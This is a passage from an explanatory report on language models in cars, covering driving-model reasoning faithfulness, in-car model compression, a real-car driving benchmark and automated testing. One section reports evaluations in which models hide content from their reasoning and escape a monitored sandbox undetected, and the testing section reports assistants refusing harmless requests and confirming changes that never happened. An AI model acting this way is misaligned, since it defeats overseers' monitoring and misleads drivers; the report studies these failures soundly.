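|---|---|---|
| Images, car data and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Same, with a contradictory decision swapped in | 92.4 | 92.2 |
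| Images and car data, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Car data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, no car data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

"Car data" means the car's speed, its recent movement and the navigation goal, all supplied as text. A model given only this text scored as well as the full model, even though it had no information about other traffic. Without the car data, scores fell sharply.

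Song and colleagues next gave a model a slightly false velocity. They added a sideways component equal to 10% of the car's speed and measured how far the end of the planned path moved:

relative effect = movement of the endpoint / (0.1 × speed × time)

At 10 metres per second, the false reading alone would carry a car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. The average relative effect was 2.17, so the model's path would have moved about 6.5 metres, more than twice as far, even though its images showed a car driving straight. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, had a relative effect of 1.35.

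When the researchers mirrored the car's recent movement from left to right, the planned manoeuvre also reversed. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still gave correct arguments for the original direction. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have been wrong about which way the car was about to turn.

In the last layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the car data, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. Despite the reasoning's 19% share, swapping the decision barely changed the scores. Attention weights show where information could have come from, but an investigator needs an intervention, such as this swap, to confirm that the information mattered.

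The study's most striking result, that a model without images can score 92, exposes a weakness in the test. The test must consist mostly of moments when the next three seconds can be predicted from the last few. Reasoning about pedestrians can't raise the score when they seldom affect what the car should do. NVIDIA's largest gain, by contrast, came on scenes chosen for their difficulty.

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and found that it did not connect the reasoning to the plan. But they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right format, not agreement between the reasoning and the plan, so their result doesn't show that a reward like NVIDIA's would fail.

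### Good answers and good paths are separate skills

Faithful reasoning would also have to identify the right cause. Suppose a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian standing beside the crossing and a van parked on the right. The car continues because the light is green. The pedestrian would matter only if they stepped out, and the van doesn't matter at all. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about such differences.

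The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, answer quality was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths (its correlation with path error was −0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions.

Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 36.9%, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model that shares its language backbone, scored highest. Training for driving seems to have damaged Alpamayo-1.5's ability to answer questions about causes. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, because the software marked as wrong any answer it couldn't interpret, and a score below chance suggests there were many such answers.

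Comparing models can't show whether any one of them uses its own reasoning. Chembu and colleagues tested this directly by giving the models contradictory reasoning, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. But they used a single scene, and Manalu and colleagues found clear average effects for the same model over 349 driving events.

### What written reasoning is good for

A model's written reasoning can help engineers find faults faster. In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning before answering 6,650 multiple-choice questions about road scenes. They sorted the faults in the reasoning into nine types, such as broken logic, an overlooked turn signal or an invented object, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to label new cases. If many cases are labeled as overlooked turn signals, engineers can add more examples of turn signals to the training data.

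This labelling model receives the correct answer along with the reasoning, so it can sort recorded failures but can't give warnings while a car is moving. The faults it finds may not be the ones that caused the wrong decision. In two sizes of the Qwen model, scores for recognising objects and scenes were weakly correlated with scores for choosing actions, with coefficients mostly between −0.2 and 0.2.

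Some evidence suggests that correct intermediate facts help a model choose an action. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well twelve models chose manoeuvres in real traffic scenes. Accuracy fell by 3.3% on average when the researchers withheld answers about what was visible, by 4.1% when they withheld answers about what it meant, such as whether a sign applied to the car, and by 8.0% when they withheld both. The researchers supplied these answers, so the result does not show that the models' own reasoning helps.

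The evidence supports using a model's written reasoning only as a source of hypotheses for engineers to test. If a model wrote that cones blocked the road, an engineer can erase the cones from the log, replay it and compare the car's paths. A carmaker should not present the model's explanation to a court or a customer as the reason the car turned unless a test like this confirms it.

### General-purpose models are becoming harder to monitor

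The same question arises with the large models that write software and operate computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reading a model's written reasoning was a promising way to catch misbehaviour, though imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability.

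AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. According to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

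In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

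### Models with a tenth of a second to answer

A car doesn't need 40 minutes' worth of hidden mathematics to plan a bend. The Alpamayo version that outputs only paths already works without any written reasoning, and the time available favours that design. NVIDIA measured these times on a powerful workstation graphics card:

| Step | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the images and other inputs | 20 ms | 20 ms |
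| Writing the reasoning (40 tokens) | 70 ms | none |
| Computing the path | 9 ms | 9 ms |
| Total | 99 ms | 29 ms |

NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical time limit for driving. Each token takes 1.75 milliseconds, so a second sentence of the same length would exceed the limit by bringing the total to about 169 milliseconds. On a slower computer, even one sentence may take too long. NVIDIA suggests that future models could write reasoning only in dangerous or ambiguous situations, but then there would be no written reasoning for situations the model misclassified as simple.

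A car that plans ten times a second would produce 36,000 sentences an hour, too many for a person to read during the drive. Software could read them instead, using NVIDIA's agreement check to flag any path that contradicts its sentence. With all three rewards, the small model scored 0.83 for agreement, so about 17% of its paths failed the check. At ten plans a second, that would be more than one alarm every second, although the rate in ordinary driving may be lower than on NVIDIA's test scenes. The check is therefore better suited to choosing which recordings engineers should review than to triggering the brakes.

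Losing the written reasoning matters less in a car than in the institute's sandbox tests, because a planned path consists of positions and speeds, which a runtime monitor can check without that reasoning. A software agent, by contrast, can issue almost any command, and its purpose may be hard to infer from a single step.

When a model produces no text, investigators depend on the log. The log should record the exact images and other inputs, the model version, the random seed, the planned path and the monitor's decision, so that engineers can replay the seconds before a wrong turn and change one input at a time. They can take as long as they need, because the limit of a tenth of a second applies only while the vehicle is driving.

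## Are small task-specific models safer than general-purpose ones?

A driving model that must respond within a tenth of a second can only be so large, because larger models need more computation per token. Voice assistants have more time, but the infotainment computers they run on have little spare memory. A carmaker that wants to run a language model in the car will therefore need a small one, which some researchers think would also be safer.

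Chen and colleagues suggested that small task-specific models are safer after their 2024 study of routes in Virginia, but the study tested only three models, too few to settle the question, and they did not rank consistently by size. The one small model, Mistral 7B, was also general-purpose. "Small" and "task-specific" are separate properties, since a company can train a very large model for one job or a small one for many.

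"Safer" is also too vague to test. An engineer could measure at least six things:

| Property | What to measure | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | Share of requests that produce exactly the right tool call | Training for that task |
| Behaviour on unfamiliar input | The same share for requests unlike the training examples | Breadth of training |
| Size of the output space | Number of different commands the car will accept | The software around the model |
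| Response time | Seconds from request to action | Size of the model and speed of the hardware |
| Working offline | Share of functions that still work without a network | Whether the model fits in the car |
| Ease of testing | Time needed to repeat every test after a change | Number of functions and control over updates |

### Fitting a model into a car's memory

The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to calculate:

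memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

"Parameter" is another word for a weight. Models usually store each one in 16 bits. Quantization means storing the weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits, which cuts the memory to a quarter:

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8 billion | 7.6 GB | 1.9 GB |
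| Phi-3 mini, cut down once | 2.8 billion | 5.6 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Phi-3 mini, cut down twice | 1.8 billion | 3.6 GB | 0.9 GB |

Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.262 becomes 0.3. Each change is small, but the model adds up billions of slightly wrong products, and this can change which token it outputs when two were almost equally likely.

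The two smaller versions of Phi-3 mini come from Mercedes-Benz. In *Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling*, Sowti Khiabani, Atif and colleagues (2025) compressed the Microsoft model to run on a car's infotainment computer, and report that it then used less than 2 GB of memory. The weights take up most of this, but the computer also has to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation. For each token, the smallest version stores two lists of 2,688 numbers in each of 24 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.26 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

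A smaller model is also faster, because the processor has to read all the weights from memory for every token. The smallest version generated 11 tokens a second without a special AI chip, which requires reading about 10 GB of weights each second. At that rate, Gemma 3 27B would need more than a second per token, even if it fit in the car's memory.

Eleven tokens a second is enough for simple commands. A 20-token tool call takes about 1.8 seconds, plus the time to process the request. A 60-token spoken reply takes another 5.5 seconds, so the car should carry out the tool call before the model finishes the reply. The model used about four of the computer's seven processor cores while generating text. A carmaker would have to make sure this doesn't slow down the map or the reversing camera.

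### What compression removed

Quantization alone would have brought Phi-3 mini down to 1.9 GB. Sowti Khiabani and colleagues also used pruning, which removes whole parts of a model. Phi-3 mini has 32 layers, and each one takes in a list of numbers and outputs a changed list. The researchers looked for the eight neighbouring layers that changed the list least, measured by the angle between the list before them (a) and the list after them (b):

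angle = arccos((a · b) / (|a| × |b|))

With only two numbers per list, a might be (3, 4) and b (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 24, and each list has a vector length of 5, so the angle is arccos(24/25), or about 16 degrees. A small angle suggests that the model can work without those layers. The researchers removed eight consecutive layers from the last third of the model, which left 2.8 billion parameters. For the smallest version, they also shortened the lists inside each layer by dropping the numbers that were least active on sample text.

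After pruning, the model could barely form a coherent sentence. A short period of retraining on web text restored its grammar, but the model had lost almost all its factual knowledge. The researchers then trained it on another 15 billion tokens and on examples of instructions and replies.

This loss barely showed in scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The original model scored 70%, and the pruned model scored 65% after the short retraining, when its knowledge was supposedly almost gone. After the longer retraining and the instruction examples, the researchers found its answers noticeably better, but its score fell to 56%. A carmaker that relied on MMLU would have picked the worse assistant, so carmakers have to test a compressed model on the job it will do in the car.

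### Accuracy on vehicle commands

For that job, Sowti Khiabani and colleagues trained the models on 25,000 machine-written examples. One request was "Warm up my seat and set the mood to Malibu Sunset". The correct output calls one function to set the seat heating to level 3 and another to set the ambient light to that colour scheme, and adds a short message to the driver. The model writes each function's name as a single special token, so it can't misspell the name.

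The researchers tried two training methods. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to the original table of weights. For a table of 3,072 by 3,072 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 9.4 million numbers, while the researchers' LoRA setting adjusts about 590,000. Where the two methods' results differed, the results table shows both. All versions used 4-bit weights.

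| Parameters | Correct tool calls | MMLU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 86% | 66% | 6.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 88% | 50–51% | 9.4 |
| 1.8 billion | 84–86% | 32–35% | 11.0 |

A tool call counted as correct only if the function and all its settings matched the reference. Mercedes-Benz's existing speech system scored 75%. Removing half of the parameters barely reduced accuracy on the trained task, but the smallest model's exam score fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing.

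This is good evidence that a small model can handle a narrow job. It isn't evidence that a small model is better than a large one, because the study reports no tool-call score for a large general-purpose model, or for Phi-3 mini before the training. The study also doesn't report the number of test requests, so differences of two points mean little. If a machine wrote the test requests in the same style as the training examples, real drivers will probably get worse results. About one in seven tool calls was still wrong, an error rate that is tolerable for seat heating but not for headlights.

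The earlier maze study also suggests that training for a task matters more than model size. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored at chance before it was trained on the task, but afterward it outscored the much larger GPT-4o, as long as it was given the paths' measurements.

### BMW's search for the right compromise

Each compressed version of a model has its own errors. Three base models, four levels of compression and five training methods would give an engineer 60 candidates to compare. In *Small models, high quality*, Menzel and Kohl describe how BMW and Google Cloud automated this search. The software compresses a model, trains it on car-related data, loads it onto a copy of the infotainment system running in a data centre, and records its memory use, response time and answer quality. BMW's Céline Laurent-Winter says engineers can now improve a model in hours instead of days.

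The two companies also explored knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can become more capable this way than by training on the correct answers alone, but it may also copy the teacher's mistakes.

Menzel and Kohl give no accuracy results, so their account shows that the process works but not that the models are safe. Some of the quality measures they list would also be misleading for vehicle commands. ROUGE and BLEU score a reply by how many words or phrases it shares with a reference answer. "I have turned the headlights off" shares five of its six words with "I have turned the headlights on", so it would score highly even when the driver wanted the headlights on. Comparing the tool calls, as Mercedes-Benz did, avoids this problem.

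The automation still helps with safety because engineers can repeat the same tests on every candidate. Suppose a carmaker writes 500 requests for each of eight functions. At 11 tokens a second and 80 tokens per reply, the smallest Mercedes-Benz model would answer all 4,000 in about eight hours, so one infotainment computer could run the full set overnight after each change.

A model stored in the car also stays the same until the carmaker updates it. A cloud provider can replace its model at any time, and the carmaker's test results may no longer apply to the new one. Carmakers can get the same stability from a large cloud model if the contract fixes the version, so this advantage comes from controlling updates, not from the model's size.

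### A short list of possible commands

The Mercedes-Benz study lists four functions that change something in the car. The ambient light has 14 colour schemes. The seat heating has 16 settings (four levels for each of four seats), and the windows have eight (open or close for each of four windows). The temperature has 152, because each of four zones can be set to any of 25 whole degrees in Fahrenheit or 13 in Celsius. The model can therefore issue 190 different commands through these functions, and an engineer could try every one in a parked car.

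Free text has no such limit. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can test a meaningful share of them.

A short list of commands therefore makes a model safer, but a carmaker can give the same list to a model of any size. Software can use constrained decoding to block every token that doesn't continue one of the 190 commands, or it can check the finished command and reject it if it isn't on the list. If the list has no command for the headlights, neither a small model nor a large one can turn them off.

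A model limited to the 190 valid commands can still choose the wrong one, such as closing a window when the driver wanted it open. Testing every command doesn't rule out these errors, because engineers can't test every sentence a driver might say.

### Unfamiliar requests

Training on a narrow set of examples does little to prepare a model for anything else. The taxi model trained on shortest routes, for example, usually failed after a single forced detour. Training for one task can also damage a model's other abilities. This seems to have made Alpamayo-1.5 worse at answering questions about causes.

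Which kind of model makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how often the unfamiliar comes up. Suppose a specialised model gets 2% of familiar requests wrong and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while a general-purpose model gets 6% and 15% wrong. If u is the share of unfamiliar requests, the two models make equally many errors when

2 × (1 − u) + 40 × u = 6 × (1 − u) + 15 × u

which gives u = 4/29, or about 14%. Below that share, the specialised model makes fewer errors. These figures are invented, but a carmaker could measure the real ones from recorded requests.

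Counting errors is not enough to judge safety, though, because unfamiliar requests may be the more dangerous ones. A driver asks for more heat every winter morning, and a mistake delays them by a few seconds. They may say "there's smoke coming from under the bonnet" only once, but a mistake then could be much more serious.

Small models may also be worse at declining requests they can't fulfill. Sowti Khiabani and colleagues added 500 impossible requests to their training data, such as asking the car to teleport to Hawaii, and paired each with a polite refusal. These examples made up about 2% of the data. They don't cover ordinary requests that fail, and the study doesn't report how often the model refused correctly.

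The paper does give the model's reply to a vague request, "It's stuffy here, can you do something?" The 2.8-billion-parameter version set the driver's fan to level 3. Most drivers would be happy with that, but the model could also have opened a window or asked what the driver wanted.

On CAR-bench, written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more reliable at reporting missing tools and information. But on a small model in a car generating 11 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would take 18 seconds, and the driver would have used the button by then. Checks written in ordinary code suit such a model better because they take almost no time and can stop it from acting on a missing value.

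### A general-purpose model drives a Toyota

The evidence so far comes from voice commands, mazes and simulated trips. In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues published DrivingBench, which instead tested large, unmodified general-purpose models steering a real car. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo*, contrasts these models with systems built for driving and trained on enormous amounts of driving data, such as Waymo's and Tesla's.

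The car was a 2022 Toyota Corolla with an add-on computer on the windscreen. This ran a modified version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, which turned the models' commands into movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brakes. The models ran on a laptop or in the cloud and had three tools:

- **observe** returned pictures from two forward-facing cameras, the speed, the steering angle and the time left on the current command.
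- **set_motion** took a direction, a steering percentage, a speed, a duration of 5 to 60 seconds and a short reason for the record.
- **stop_now** applied the brakes.

In earlier versions, the models could draw a path or give distances in metres. They judged distances too poorly for this to work, so the team switched to percentages, which a model could compare with the measured steering.

The course ran for 127 metres between small cones in an empty car park, with one left turn, two right turns and a finish zone marked in blue. Software rejected any requested speed above 3.5 metres per second (12.6 km/h), and a person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation. After a failure, the operator asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong.

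The scores measure how far along the course the car got. The delay is the median time between a model's previous tool call and its next motion command.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

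GPT-6 Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds from its first command to reach the finish zone, moving at about a third of walking pace. A person would need well under a minute. The attempt cost $7.74 in computing, according to Ramabadran and colleagues' leaderboard, which lists the same four models.

The result is still remarkable for a model that probably had no special training for driving. But on the first attempt, the only one a driver gets on a public road, the best model covered half the course and the other three failed at the first bend. The operator ended all ten failed attempts by braking, and the vehicle hit nothing.

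Eight of the eleven attempts ended at that first bend, where a diagonal line of cones marked the left edge of the lane and the models took it for the right edge. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out the sides from the colours of the cones, but the colours had no meaning. Before its third attempt it wrote that it would ignore them, then sent two commands to drive straight on and failed in the same place. Grok 4.6 planned to send each new command before the last one ran out, but every command in its next attempt came too late. The fact that a model correctly describes its mistake is therefore no evidence that it will stop making it.

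### The cost of slow answers

In DrivingBench, the car kept moving while the model generated its next command, until the current command ran out. The car typically travelled 4 metres between the last picture GPT-6 Astra received and the start of its next command. It rolled 7.4 metres in 17 seconds before the last command of Grok 4.6's second attempt. Even with Astra's delay of 4.9 seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 68 metres between the picture and the command.

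Stopping the car to plan didn't solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 let its commands run out and planned while the car stood still. The Corolla could not turn its wheels until it was rolling, so it was closer to the bend by the time the steering took effect. This took about 4 seconds from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

Response time is the clearest argument for purpose-built driving models. One of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, produces a sentence and a path in about a tenth of a second, roughly 50 times faster than Astra issued a command. Such a model might still not have finished the cone course, which looks nothing like a normal road, and Ramabadran and colleagues didn't test one.

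The benchmark also can't show whether larger models drive better than smaller ones. The companies don't publish the sizes of these four models, each ran in a different program or with different delays, and each had only one series of attempts. The scores also depend heavily on the distance limit. A point on the course counted if the car was within 4 metres of the centre line, but with a limit of 3 metres, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. The instructions also gave the time for a right-angle turn at 1 metre per second as about 60 seconds, when it was nearer 25.

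A runtime monitor needs to limit both the requested speed and the measured speed. In its last attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol requested 1 metre per second, well within the limit, but the car reached 2.8 because the Toyota's own controller built up too much acceleration while the car was stationary. A limit on requested speed would not have caught this. The team had a second limit that shut the system down if the measured speed stayed above 6 metres per second.

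General-purpose models are also less predictable because they can refuse a task, which a model that outputs only paths can't do. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive, depending on how the instructions and tools described the task. A refusal in a parked car is harmless and may be sensible, but a refusal halfway round a bend would leave the car without a driver, so engineers would need a fallback controller ready to take over.

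### A small model on board and a large one in the cloud

Carmakers are combining the two kinds of model in voice assistants. Menzel and Kohl describe a common approach in which a small model in the car handles frequent requests and passes complex ones to a large model in the cloud. One of their examples of a complex request is a search for a vegetarian restaurant along the route that is open now and has more than four stars.

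In April 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced a partnership with the American start-up Liquid AI to run language models inside its cars in North America, aiming for a first production deployment in the second half of the year. Le Fil IA's *Mercedes lance une IA embarquée qui fonctionne même sans réseau* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article from the French site 01net, reported on 11 November that the rollout had begun with the E-Class and CLE. Drivers mostly ask about navigation, the radio, ventilation and phone calls, and the new assistant can handle these requests without a network. The previous one could do little more than the basics where coverage was poor.

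According to Le Fil IA, the car switches to cloud models when a question is too hard for the onboard model. Le Fil IA doesn't explain how the car recognises such a question, and the mixed design can fail if the car gets this wrong. If the small model makes the decision, it has to detect when a question is beyond its abilities, which small models may do badly.

Suppose drivers make 900 simple requests and 100 hard ones. Both models get 5% of the simple ones wrong. On the hard ones, the small model is wrong 60% of the time and the large one 10%. The system recognises only 70 of the 100 hard requests:

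| Situation | Wrong answers | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Every hard request goes to the cloud | 55 | 0 |
| 70 hard requests go to the cloud, 30 stay in the car | 70 | 0 |
| No network, and the small model tries everything | 105 | 0 |
| No network, and the car declines the 70 it recognises as hard | 63 | 70 |

The third row is the dangerous case because a driver who has had good answers all week can lose the signal in a mountain valley and then get answers from a much weaker model in the same voice. If the system has already classified a request as too hard for the onboard model, it should tell the driver that it can't answer until the connection returns.

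A carmaker could use conformal prediction to set a confidence threshold for accepting the small model's output. Compression changes the model's probabilities, so engineers would have to set the threshold using the compressed version.

A fixed rule for routing requests is easier to test. Volkswagen's 2024 assistant, for instance, gave ChatGPT no access to vehicle functions. A carmaker could likewise require that only the onboard model send commands to the windows or heating, while general questions go to the cloud. The rule won't fit every request, since "it's stuffy here" could be a command or a complaint about the weather, but misrouting such a request leads at worst to an unhelpful answer.

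A car may also use several large models. The assistant in the 2027 Mercedes-Benz C-Class selects ChatGPT, Microsoft Bing or Google Gemini depending on the task, according to PCWPlus' *Három mesterséges intelligenciát költöztet az új C-osztályba a Mercedes* (August 2026). Engineers then have to test each model with the car, as well as the software that selects the model.

Switching between models can also lose information. A driver might tell the onboard model to avoid toll roads, then ask for a vegetarian restaurant, a request that goes to a cloud model. If the toll setting exists only in the onboard model's conversation, the cloud model may plan a route that uses a toll road. Ordinary software in the car should store such settings and add them to every route request. It should also apply the same permission checks to both models' commands, because even if the cloud model has more data on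 restaurants, it has no better information about whether the car is moving.

Late replies are another hazard. Suppose a driver asks to open the window and the request goes to the cloud. The connection is slow, so after two seconds the onboard model opens the window. The driver closes it before joining the motorway, and then the cloud's reply arrives and opens it again at 120 km/h. To prevent this, the car can give each request a number and a time limit, accept only the first valid command for that number, and discard anything that comes later.

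## Testing before release and what safety standards ask for

Engineers can write a test for a late reply because they know what the fault looks like. Other faults appear only with a particular wording, and a driver can phrase one request in thousands of ways. Researchers at BMW therefore use software that writes requests, sends them to the assistant and grades the replies.

### Searching for requests that fail

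*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds test requests from a list of features. For navigation, these include the kind of place, its rating, the driver's politeness and slips such as a missing word. The software picks a combination, and a language model turns it into a sentence such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

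The 13 navigation features allow 11.7 million combinations. Trying them all at five seconds each would take nearly two years, so the software searches selectively. It keeps the requests with the worst replies, swaps features between them and changes a few at random. For example, combining requests for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 might produce a request for an Italian bar rated 5.

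*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) described an earlier version of the software in January. That version found on average 2.5 times as many failures as simpler methods, but it concentrated on the kinds of request that had already failed. The newer version also rewards requests that differ from earlier ones. On an open-source navigation assistant, this raised the share of failure types covered from 75% to 86%, although the software found fewer failures in total.

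The table shows the average number of failures that random requests and the original search found in BMW's own navigation assistant in two hours.

| Model in the assistant | Random requests | Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 103 | 152 |
| GPT-5 | 123 | 191 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 148 | 245 |

GPT-5 failed more often than GPT-4o here. The reverse was true in BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, where random requests produced about 32 failures with GPT-5 and 281 with GPT-4o. A carmaker therefore has to test a model separately for each job. The counts depend on how many requests each model could answer in two hours, so they are not failure rates.

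Not every failure is dangerous. For navigation, part of the grade is a weighted score for relevance (0.55), brevity (0.30) and offering a next step (0.15). A reply fails if it scores below 0.75. A relevant but very long-winded reply that offers a next step would score 0.70, so it would fail even if it named the right restaurant.

The car-control test is more informative because ordinary code compares the final state of the car with the state the driver requested. A BMW expert reviewed GPT-5's failures in this test and sorted them into six types, listed here from most to least common:

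| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring part of a request | The assistant turned on the seat heating but left two lights on |
| Leaving a device off | The driver said "Turn the headlights", and they stayed off |
| Asking an unnecessary question | The driver had already given the temperature |
| Changing something else | The assistant also changed the windows and headlights |
| Confirming a change that did not happen | The assistant reported that the headlights were off, but they had not changed |
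| Refusing a harmless request | The driver asked the car to "kill the fan" |

The paper illustrates both an unrequested change and a false confirmation with the same spoken reply, so both may describe one test. False confirmations are the most worrying type for a driver, who has no reason to check something the car has just confirmed.

### Four programs looking for missing warnings

The DeepTest 2026 competition used the same approach to find cases where an assistant answered a question about a car's manual but left out a safety warning. Each competing program had two hours to question an open-source assistant and another two to question BMW's. The organisers ran every combination of two manuals and two language models six times. They rejected questions of 25 words or more and close repeats of earlier questions.

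Of the four programs, Exida's generated a situation, such as rushing to the airport with a young child in freezing weather, and built a question around it. Warnless retested warnings more often if the assistant had already omitted them. ATLAS prioritised warnings it had not yet tested, and added "um" or dropped words to imitate speech. CRISP combined stock phrases with risky conditions such as icy roads, and tried to write questions that would draw short answers.

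These are the shares of questions that failed, averaged over the two manuals from the results of Sorokin and colleagues:

| Program | Open-source, GPT-4o-mini | Open-source, GPT-5-Chat | BMW, GPT-4o-mini | BMW, GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exida | 66% | 80.5% | 45% | 37% |
| Warnless | 58.5% | 60.5% | 31% | 23.5% |
| ATLAS | 51.5% | 53.5% | 34% | 31% |
| CRISP | 32% | 29% | 16% | 36.5% |
| Random baseline | 34.5% | 34% | 23.5% | 20.5% |

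Exida had the highest average failure rate, at 57%. ATLAS won the competition because the score also counted how many different warnings a program could make the assistant omit and how varied the failing questions were. CRISP had the lowest failure rate of the four but found the most failures, 898, presumably because its stock phrases allowed it to generate more questions.

Exida designed its questions to make the assistant fail, so the 57% does not estimate how often drivers get an unsafe answer. Even the random baseline asked only about subjects that have a warning in the manual, and many drivers' questions are about other subjects. If 5% of real questions called for a warning and the assistant omitted it in 22% of those cases, the failure rate for all questions would be 0.05 × 0.22, or 1.1%. A carmaker needs a random sample of its drivers' questions to estimate the real rate.

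The newer model did not clearly improve the open-source assistant, and it failed more often on Exida's questions. In BMW's assistant, GPT-5-Chat failed less often against every program except CRISP, where the failure rate more than doubled. All five programs found fewer distinct warnings that BMW's assistant omitted. The random baseline, for example, found omissions for about 20% of the manual's warnings, down from about 39%. Some of this drop could be due to speed, since a slower model answers fewer questions in two hours and has fewer chances to fail.

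### How well can a model grade another model?

Nobody can read thousands of replies after every software update, so these tests use a second language model to judge them. BMW has compared such models' judgments with people's on two kinds of answer.

In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4's judgments of an in-car assistant's answers with those of quality-assurance staff. The assistant, BMW's CarExpert, answered 103 questions that BMW experts had written about a car's manual. The staff judged whether each answer was relevant and whether it was accurate, meaning that it matched the passages CarExpert had retrieved. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the staff on relevance for 90.2% of the answers and on accuracy for 92.2%.

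Agreement can be a misleading measure. If the experts had approved 93 of the 103 answers, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 90% of the time. The judges also missed mistakes that mattered. One answer confused the car's "standby" and "idle" states. Another said that the lane change warning light means the driver should brake immediately, when the system warns of vehicles alongside or approaching from behind in the next lane. A driver who believed this might brake hard in front of another car.

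The other study, *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (Habicht, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well language models judge restaurant recommendations. It did not test BMW's live assistant. It used 100 requests in Berlin and Munich, each with one suitable recommendation and five that were each wrong in one respect: distance, opening hours, cuisine, price or rating. The best judge, DeepSeek-R1, got about two of the 600 recommendations wrong. A group of three small models, which discussed each case until they agreed, accepted about 61 of the 500 bad recommendations.

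Good judges had trouble only with price. Some accepted a cheap restaurant when the driver had asked for a "top-tier" one, reasoning that top-tier need not mean expensive. That interpretation is reasonable, so some apparent judging errors come from vague requests. The test data also needed human review, because GPT-4 had written the recommendations and people had to correct about 30% of them.

### Correcting the measured failure rate

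The DeepTest judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of 0.824 on 1,000 example answers. Applied to failures, the score is

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (2 × failures caught + failures missed + false alarms)

Two judges can have the same F1 score but give different estimates of the failure rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are failures. A judge that catches 164 of them and raises 34 false alarms has an F1 score of 0.824 and gives an estimated failure rate of 19.8%, close to the true 20%. Another judge that catches 140 and raises no false alarms also scores 0.824, but its estimate is only 14%.

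To correct a measured rate, engineers need two other figures. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 that uses both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

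true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

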